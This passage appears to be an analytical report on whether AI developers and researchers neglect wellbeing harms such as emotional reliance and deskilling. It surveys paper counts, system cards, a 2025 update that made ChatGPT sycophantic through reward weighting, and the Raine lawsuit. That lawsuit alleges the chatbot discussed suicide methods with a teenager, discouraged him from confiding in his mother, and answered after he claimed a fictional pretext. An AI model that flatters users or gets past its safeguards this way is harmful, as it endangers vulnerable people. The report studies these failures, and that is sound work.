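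Weidinger and Isaac also say who should fill this gap. They consider model developers best placed to test capability, application developers and public authorities to study users, and outside bodies to assess effects on society and the economy. They call the responsibility shared, but they mostly assign model developers the tests those developers already run. This division also suits the largest companies poorly, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make both the models and the most popular applications.

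### Developers' reports and outside studies

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers issued with new models, along with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report on each topic, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

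Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues selected the sources. They found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so nearly all of them included a test, while a developer's report lost points for each topic it omitted. Even without the comparison, the developers' average is low, because it falls below the score for a vague mention.

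Sensitive content received the most consistent coverage. Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models help explain why. One interviewee said that companies worried about their reputation are "very focused on toxicity" because it already has a place in corporate risk management. Another found toxicity easier to define and measure than the other topics. A third said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulation, and that companies were playing down bias because of the political climate.

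Weighted by the number of models in each quarter, the average score for sensitive content fell from about 1.1 in 2022 to 0.8 in the first three quarters of 2025. Over the same period, bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and environmental cost from 1.7 to 0.2. If testing for offensive text had pushed other topics out of these reports, its score should have held steady or risen while theirs fell. A general loss of interest in disclosure fits these figures better than crowding out does, although the mix of developers changed over those years and a company can run a test without publishing it.

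Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because those depend on how a model is deployed. That makes sense for a study of release reports, but it means their large survey of "social impacts" cannot show whether anyone tests for emotional reliance.

For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for keywords on a range of harms. Discrimination and hate speech appeared throughout 2022–2025, while deskilling and addiction hardly appeared. A keyword search counts a passing mention the same as a full test and may miss a test that a company files under another name, but the difference is large. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on harms that the law covers, that put customers off and that are easy to identify in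 a text. They add that researchers prefer problems where they can expect progress, and that universities tend to follow industry. They present these reasons as their own perception, though the interviews by Reuel and colleagues support several of them.

### Wellbeing in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since made wellbeing a regular subject of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with long conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to notice it from the context. The card also includes tests for users under 18 in six categories: eating disorders, self-harm, sexual content, gore, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and emotional reliance. OpenAI had introduced a general test for emotional reliance in October 2025. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in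 all six categories. OpenAI chose unusually hard cases, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Anthropic groups its tests under headings that include user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity, as in the system card for Claude Opus 5. In its account of how it protects users, the company describes one set of tests that use single messages about suicide or self-harm. Some messages clearly come from a person in crisis, some are ambiguous, and some are harmless, such as a question about prevention research. The harmless messages check whether the model refuses requests it should answer.

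These tests find problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely fixed this on its own website by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This fix is quick, but it protects only people who use the model there, because businesses that build their own products on the model write their own instructions. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

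Developers now test considerably more subjects than they did in 2023, but their method is much the same. A test for emotional reliance checks whether the model's reply breaks the company's rules, for instance by presenting the chatbot as a substitute for friends. In effect, the developer tests the part of a wellbeing harm that is visible in the text and treats it as a content-level harm. This is worth doing, and it is what one would expect if the main obstacle to testing for wellbeing harms had been the difficulty of measuring them.

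Work on societal harm has made less progress. OpenAI opens the GPT-6 Astra card with the seven most important points about the launch's safety. Most concern cyberattacks, attempts to get round safeguards, and the model's own misbehaviour. The safety of users in high-risk conversations comes last, and none of the seven is about jobs, politics or lost skills. This suggests that if anything is competing with wellbeing for space in 2026, it is the risk from powerful models rather than slurs, although the order of a summary doesn't show how OpenAI divides its budget.

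Some staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still find the tests too narrow. They co-wrote *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which describes evaluation as dominated by tests for failures, such as RealToxicityPrompts, and argues that developers should measure whether a model helps people live well.

### Testing the user as well as the model

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that no test of a model alone can establish what repeated use does to a person. They call a test static if it judges fixed text, and interactive if it follows how a model and its user respond to each other over many turns or sessions. People or programs can carry out either kind. For example, a test in which a thousand volunteers rate single replies is static. A simulated user that talks to the model for an hour can provide an interactive test, if experiments with real people have confirmed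 that the behaviour the test measures affects them.

Part of their case is that some behaviour, such as a chatbot's claims to have human desires, may appear only after several turns. They also object that using a fixed set of prompts treats all users as alike, when models have been found to vary their refusals of dangerous requests according to who the user seems to be. An average score could hide poor treatment of one group. For studies of users, they recommend measuring whether people follow the chatbot's suggestions, give away personal information or later regret their decisions.

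This argument is too strong for some harms. If a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it understands them better than their friends do, a test of single replies can catch it, although the test can't show how many teenagers would be affected. The argument is much harder to answer for deskilling, which can happen without any bad reply for a tester to find. A student may get a correct, polite and clear solution to every problem for a year and end up unable to solve one alone.

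The main objections are practical, starting with cost. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment that compares two groups needs about

n = 16 / d²

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1, small for one person but important across hundreds of millions, requires 1,600 people per group. If 30% drop out over several months, the researchers have to recruit about 4,600 in total and pay them all. RealToxicityPrompts needed one machine for six days.

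Chat logs are cheaper and show how people really behave, but they are private, and users may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Public collections such as WildChat avoid part of this problem because people contributed their conversations voluntarily. But volunteers may not be typical, and someone ashamed of depending on a chatbot seems unlikely to volunteer.

Logs also lack a control group. If the heaviest users turn out to be the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may use it more, or a bereavement may have caused both. Researchers could ask a random half of their volunteers to stop using chatbots for several months, but some would quietly carry on. Simulated users would avoid the delay and the danger to real people, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that simulations give a flattened picture of marginalised groups, which may include some of the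 people most at risk.

A developer could partly get around the problem by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and comparing the groups after a few months. That would show which version leads to more dependence, but not whether people would be better off with neither. Outside researchers can run small studies of this kind, but only the companies can run them with millions of users, and they would need consent to link users' conversations to their answers to questions about friendships and mental health.

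## Two counts of research papers and an experiment on attention

Studies of users are slow and expensive, so they are likely to be scarce in the research literature as well as in developers' reports. Two teams checked by counting papers, and both found very little on wellbeing harm. However, both relied on short lists of search words, and one looked almost entirely at technical conferences.

### Papers from five companies and six universities

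In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined how much research deals with AI systems once people are using them. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most records came from OpenAlex, an open index of research. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so the team took those from Anthropic's website. They also added papers from OpenAI's website.

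To find the safety papers, they first searched for more than 20 words, including "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which cut the collection roughly in half. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out most of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also used a model to sort these into eight categories, such as alignment, ethics and bias, and "post-deployment risks", which covers addictiveness and sycophancy.

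Papers in this field often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit for its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, it counts as half an OpenAI paper. Counted this way, the collection has 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Safety made up 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university ones. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly of models not yet released to the public.

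A separate keyword search covered eight topics that Strauss and colleagues consider risky in deployed products, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. It found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6%. Companies had written 6 papers and universities 16 on one of the topics, "behavioural" risk, which covers persuasion and sycophancy. Strauss and colleagues report that none of these papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

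The 4% is a share of all papers on generative AI, not just safety papers, and most of them are about making models work better. Not all 67 papers were about safety, either. Strauss and colleagues report the proportion of papers on each topic that counted as safety research, which ranges from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Applying those proportions gives about 114 safety papers on the eight topics, or roughly 16% of the 693 safety papers in the adjusted collection. The share is a little lower if some papers fall under two topics. Some readers may still think 16% is too low.

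The finding on addiction is weaker than it looks. The behavioural search terms were forms of "sycophancy" and "persuasion", plus "addictive" and "reward hacking". The list has no terms for loneliness or attachment and apparently omits "addiction" and "companion", so an abstract about "addiction to companion chatbots" would not match. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, so some of the 22 behavioural papers may not concern users at all. The medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a study of teenagers asking a chatbot about depression would count only if its title or abstract used one of them. To enter the collection at all, a paper needed a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract, and a study of lonely people and their "AI companion" might use none of these.

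The eight-way sorting gives better evidence of neglect, because the model classified papers by a definition that includes addictiveness rather than by these keywords. The model also put few papers under post-deployment risks. But each paper could have only one category, so some relevant work was counted elsewhere, including several papers on sycophancy that went into alignment.

More importantly for the question of crowding out, Strauss and colleagues compare research before and after deployment, not research on offensive text and research on wellbeing. Work on bias, which is closely related to the original work on toxic text, also declined at the companies, until only universities gave it much attention. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which keep offensive text away from users, though some work on toxicity was probably counted under alignment or testing.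 Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial pressure and a philosophy of existential risk, neither of which is research on offensive text. They support this explanation with examples of changing priorities at OpenAI and elsewhere, but they do not test it.

### Ten papers among 18,000

Chalkidis and Søgaard asked something closer to this report's question. Their survey of developers' documents covers 29 entries in seven model families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek. This is the more careful half of their work, because they read each keyword match to check that it had the intended meaning. For OpenAI, the survey ends with the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, two months before the company introduced its general test for emotional reliance. It therefore describes the first three years of the chatbot boom rather than what developers do now.

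The other half is a search of titles and abstracts from the leading technical conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning, and the ACL family, which covers language processing. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, up from about 600 in 2022. Ten concerned threats to cognitive and mental health. As shares, that is

10 / 18,000 ≈ 0.06% of all papers

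10 / 2,000 = 0.5% of safety papers

The second figure, one safety paper in 200, is fairer because most of the 18,000 papers had nothing to do with any harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling from 2022 to 2025. They found two on addiction, one about software that suggests breaks to its users and one calling for regulation to prevent "digital heroin".

The count of ten may be too low. The appendix lists "over-reliance" with a hyphen, so a literal search would miss "overreliance". The appendix also omits "sycophancy", "companion" and "loneliness". Some terms for other topics could produce false matches. For example, "representation" appears under fairness, but in machine learning it usually means the way a model encodes data. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they used narrower terms for the conference papers, but they give only a few examples, and there were too many papers to check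 the matches by hand. They claim to show general trends, not precise numbers. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true number would be 100, still only 5% of safety papers.

The same search gives much less support to the idea that offensive text dominates the field. The two leading subjects were information hazards, meaning mainly factual errors and misinformation, and discrimination and hate speech, which Chalkidis and Søgaard count together. Malicious use came third. Violent, sexual and illegal content came fourth, with far fewer papers than the leaders. So explicit and violent text, a large part of what people mean by offensive output, was a fairly small research topic on its own.

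Hate speech ranks high only when it is counted together with fairness, and much of the research on fairness concerns decisions rather than language. *Whose Safety?*, which counted papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, found 883 on whether AI systems allocate things fairly and 690 on stereotypes and other social bias. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly may never produce an offensive sentence. The harm it does is societal, so papers about it belong to the research that work on offensive outputs is supposed to have crowded out.

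Technical researchers also paid attention to people in distress. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) counted 146 papers on dialogue systems for emotional support from 2020 to May 2024. The largest source was the annual meeting of the ACL, with 16. The researchers were trying to build systems that comfort people. They evidently considered emotional conversation a respectable subject, but they treated it more often as a product to improve than as a possible source of harm.

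### Five explanations for the gap

Chalkidis and Søgaard give five explanations, some better supported than others: regulation, corporate incentives, how tangible a harm is, the appeal of easy progress, and industry's capture of academic research.

Regulation plausibly influences which harms companies attend to, since they must obey laws against discrimination and illegal content, while few laws mention deskilling or addiction to chatbots. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed named regulation as a reason for running a test. But attention to bias faded at the companies Strauss and colleagues studied, despite the law. A better test may come from China, where the authorities announced provisional measures in 2026 on chatbots that imitate people, apparently including limits on use and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. If regulation drives attention, the documents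 for Qwen and DeepSeek should soon discuss dependence more than those for American models do.

Corporate incentives are the explanation that best fits the ranking of topics. Customers want correct answers and don't want insults, so companies have a reason to work on accuracy and offensive outputs. They have less reason to work on wellbeing, because a chatbot that tells people to log off and call a friend loses traffic. The support for this explanation comes from interviews and reasoning about profit, neither of which shows how much research would have happened under other incentives.

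Research on human-computer interaction supports the argument that a slur is more tangible than an addiction. As *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) explains, when people use AI to make decisions, reliance becomes overreliance at a fairly clear point, when the user accepts output that is wrong or harmful. There is no equivalent threshold for emotional support, because setting one would mean deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much. Researchers have used the threshold for decisions, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found 22 papers that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Evidence on companionship comes mostly from users' self-reports, online forums and platform logs.

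But tangibility can't be the whole explanation, because factual errors are a leading topic even though Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves class them as hard to identify. Checking a disputed claim can take an expert hours. Researchers study these errors anyway, perhaps because a chatbot that invents facts is hard to sell.

The claim that researchers are drawn to easy progress is harder to establish. *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. This confirms that safety researchers prefer automated metrics, but not why. The figure would be the same if they were computer scientists who had never learned to run interviews and felt no pressure to publish.

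The best evidence that industry has captured academic research comes from Strauss and colleagues' data. The companies' papers had received 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the universities' papers averaged 22. University researchers therefore read and build on company work a great deal. But Strauss and colleagues also found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the two groups, and universities kept studying bias after the companies had largely stopped. If industry had captured academic research, universities would probably have dropped bias too. Industry's influence could still be large, because researchers often move between universities and companies.

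### Psychiatry and human-computer interaction

Psychologists who study dependence on chatbots have little reason to submit their results to NeurIPS. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) covers 119 articles about harm to mental health from chatbots built on language models. The reviewers chose them from 3,137 articles they screened after searching five databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar, in September and November 2025. Of the 119, 36 concerned dependence and 15 concerned cognitive overreliance, a subject close to deskilling. Another 29 tested chatbots as a source of mental health support, 7 concerned delusions, and 32 discussed the dangers in general without new data.

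So research that barely existed at technical conferences was growing elsewhere. The 119 articles are not directly comparable with the ten papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted, because they cover several years and include preprints, and because Diel and colleagues searched much more widely. Diel and colleagues also left out articles mainly about benefits, so we can't tell from their total whether chatbots do more harm than good. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on which articles to include, mostly because they differed on how much a paper had to focus on harm.

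Human-computer interaction has its own conferences. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of children, teenagers and AI, published between 2019 and 2026. CHI, the field's main conference, supplied 71 of them. Ten came from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. This matters because Chalkidis and Søgaard checked FAccT as well as the technical venues and again found that information hazards dominated. Adding FAccT without CHI would have picked up only a small part of this research. (The 100 studies also cover bias, privacy and classroom software, so they are not a count of work on wellbeing alone.)

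| Source | Where it looked | What it counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Papers matching terms for behavioural risk | 22 of 5,105, adjusted for authorship |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Machine learning and language conferences, 2025 | Papers on threats to cognitive and mental health | 10 of about 18,000 |
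| Diel and colleagues | Five databases, searched in late 2025 | Articles on chatbots and harm to mental health | 119 |
| Saha and colleagues | Eight venues for human-computer interaction, ethics and security, 2019 to 2026 | Empirical studies of young people and AI risks of all kinds | 100 |

Researchers in these other fields have not solved the problem of measurement. Of the 36 articles on dependence, 19 looked for correlations, often between scores on a questionnaire about chatbot use and scores on one about depression or loneliness. Diel and colleagues say that the subject lacks proper experiments and well-tested scales. Many researchers borrowed questions from studies of smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody yet knows whether those questions work for people attached to a chatbot.

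Even psychiatrists and psychologists often judged the chatbot's output instead of its effect on a person. The usual method is to send a chatbot an invented message from someone in distress and compare its reply with clinical standards. Diel and colleagues placed only three studies in the next tier, in which patients use the chatbot. Saha and colleagues found something similar for protections meant for young people. Most were only proposals, and evaluations of the rest often measured technical performance without showing that children were safer.

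This pattern weakens the claim of crowding out. Medical researchers had no toxicity leaderboard to distract them, but they also began by studying single replies, because these are quick to collect and put no patient at risk. Their neglect of safety also began before modern chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that few studies of the older, scripted mental health chatbots made safety a main outcome. Scripted chatbots were unlikely to give unexpected and dangerous replies, so researchers saw less need to check for them.

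### Did one subject push out another?

Testing for crowding out requires tracking one kind of work while another grows. *Whose Safety?*, which covers 69,290 papers from seven technical conferences and three on ethics and society, comes closest to doing this. It used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics and other subjects. It defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

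| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |

Ethics grew from 4.6% of all papers at the conferences to 6.0%. If safety had taken space from ethics, that share should have fallen. The conferences almost tripled in size, so a new paper on one subject didn't have to replace a paper on another. Medical journals in 2020 had less room to expand, and some cut unrelated studies when COVID papers arrived.

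At the seven technical conferences, though, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, below the share of safety papers. But those conferences published 836 ethics papers that year, more than twice as many as all ten conferences had published in 2020. This resembles the American health aid that Carroll and colleagues traced, in which one programme's share fell without a clear fall in its funding. These figures can't rule out that ethics research would have grown faster without the boom in safety.

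The counts provide less evidence about whether work on offensive text competes with work on wellbeing, because they split work on offensive text between ethics and safety. The definitions put most research on social bias in language models under ethics, but tests of harmlessness and attempts to provoke bad replies under safety. Wellbeing has no category of its own. The 39 subdomains include one for the welfare of AI systems, which contains a single paper, but none for users who become dependent or lose skills.

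Work on catastrophic risk does not obviously crowd out work on harms to wellbeing and society in this count either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), provoking bad behaviour, or alignment training. But 28 may understate the influence of catastrophic risk, since some people work on interpretability because they worry about losing control of advanced AI.

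These results depend on where one draws the boundary between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety and found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics over roughly the same years. *Whose Safety?* counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, so critics and defenders of AI safety could each cite a count that supports their view.

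Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. In their network of authors, 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They don't try to settle whether work on existential risk takes talent and money from work on present harms, and their result is consistent with either answer. People who seldom write papers together are probably not taking many hours from each other's projects. But the two camps could still compete for the same students and grants, which a list of published papers would not show.

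The counts are good evidence that technical conferences neglected wellbeing research, but poor evidence that work on toxicity crowded it out. Crowding out normally shows up as a fall below an earlier trend, and these conferences had hardly any earlier wellbeing research, so there was little room for a fall. The convenience of toxicity scores may still have kept computer scientists from ever starting on harder problems. One could test this by following individual researchers over time to see whether those who took up toxicity had been studying users before, and whether they stopped.

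### Headlines about extinction

Competition for attention might begin long before anyone writes a paper. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry was that frightening stories about the future would make people care less about present harm.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance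 and had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the equivalent rating for present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

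One exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. Its reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in the second experiment. That drop was therefore probably a fluke, although the third experiment included no British participants and asked each person to rate more statements.

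This is fairly strong evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make ordinary people dismiss present harms. We can infer little from it about the effects of years of such coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. The present harms were also things like bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments don't show what happens to concern about emotional reliance. And they compared present harms with existential risk, so testing whether stories about slurs distract people from emotional reliance would require a different experiment.

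The results transfer even less well to the people who decide what research happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million to spend can't fund every proposal. After reading about extinction, its staff might care just as much about lonely users and still leave no money for research on them. A closer test would be to give grant reviewers a fixed sum to divide, show half of them a persuasive case for one kind of risk, and record how much money each group left for the others.

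## ChatGPT in 2025: the flattering update and the Raine lawsuit

Before a release, a company's staff divide limited time among many possible harms. OpenAI has described one release in unusual detail, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Four months later, the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his death. In each case, it matters whether the company lacked the tests to detect the problem or knew about it and carried on.

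### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. Each used preference training that combined several "reward signals", which rate the model's answers on different goals, such as being correct, being safe and being liked. When those goals conflict, the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal carries.

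The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company gave no weights, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

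R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

where P is the main signal, U is the users' feedback and w is the weight on that feedback. An honest answer to someone with a bad business plan gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, and a flattering one gets P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The ratings of the two answers are the same in both cases, and only the weight has changed.

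The update also included more recent training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, described the mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally had good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI reports no failures in these tests.

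The model had learned to please people, and the A/B test could hardly have caught this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A more sycophantic model does better on those measures, at least until its users tire of it.

Experienced staff also talked to each new model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some thought this one felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Employees described a clearer warning in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if that discussion never reached the formal review,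 but that would be a serious gap in the review.

OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because the numbers were good and the people who had tried it liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, its responses validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

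No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and "mirroring", but their work was not yet part of that process. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* traces the company's first study of users' emotional wellbeing to a flirtatious voice feature of May 2024, almost a year before the update. The controlled studies of reliance grew out of that work, a collaboration with MIT. A shortage of research therefore does little to explain the missing test. Sycophancy is also one of the easier wellbeing problems to score, and within a week of withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised a test for it.

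The company also promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against launching was a tester's judgement. Its other remedy, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, is less reassuring, because a person who depends on a chatbot for companionship may be very satisfied with it for years.

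### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI admits

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They claim that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people of its dangers, and that both contributed to their son's death.

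Adam died two weeks before the flattering update. The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's apology for that update as evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic, but the apology concerns a version he never used, so it is weak evidence about his conversations. However, OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message Adam sent. It flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If those confidence scores can be read as probabilities, about 100 or more of the 181 messages concerned self-harm. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, and by March he was using the product for nearly four hours a day. The Raines allege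 that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a farewell letter. No safeguard ended a conversation or notified his parents.

The lawyers also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. This comparison is weak evidence because ChatGPT's count presumably includes every time it recommended a suicide hotline.

OpenAI answered in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI,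 Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

OpenAI also argued that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release and that Section 230, a law that has largely shielded online platforms from lawsuits, bars the claims. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* also quotes the company's objection that the complaint used selected parts of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's selection.

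The two sides' numbers are compatible, since a hundred referrals would be roughly one for every four flagged messages. The Raines also say ChatGPT gently suggested that Adam reach out for help and then kept talking. On both accounts, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs that he was in danger. The parties disagree about what it should have done next and whether it caused his death.

The Raines say the conversation continued partly because of a conflict in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. They allege that it required ChatGPT to refuse help with self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. On one occasion, they say, ChatGPT gave crisis resources, then answered after Adam claimed to be developing a fictional character. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations, citing its memory, humanlike expressions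 of empathy and offers to talk more. They infer this intent from those features, and OpenAI denies that holding people's attention is its goal.

OpenAI made its clearest admissions in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but doesn't name Adam or concede anything about his conversations. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

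OpenAI admitted that a separate classifier meant to block such answers sometimes failed, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was. The Raines allege a similar failure with the last photograph Adam uploaded. They say the moderation software gave it a self-harm score of 0%, although it showed his preparations.

But continuing to talk was also OpenAI's policy. Since early 2023, it had trained its models to respond to suicidal users with empathy and direct them to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. If a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, a small team could review the conversation and report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

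*Raine v. OpenAI* was ongoing as of March 2026, according to an online encyclopedia's entry on the case. Other lawsuits have followed. Kristie Carrier filed a wrongful-death suit in the same court in June 2026 (*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026), and the Florida Attorney General's Office has sued both OpenAI and Altman. At the end of August, Fried and Mills reported in *AI safety gaps* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and others still faced multiple lawsuits over suicides.

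### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* what percentage of its users showed signs of a crisis or emotional reliance. UnHerd (2025) put ChatGPT's audience that month at around 800 million people a week, so these percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
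|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

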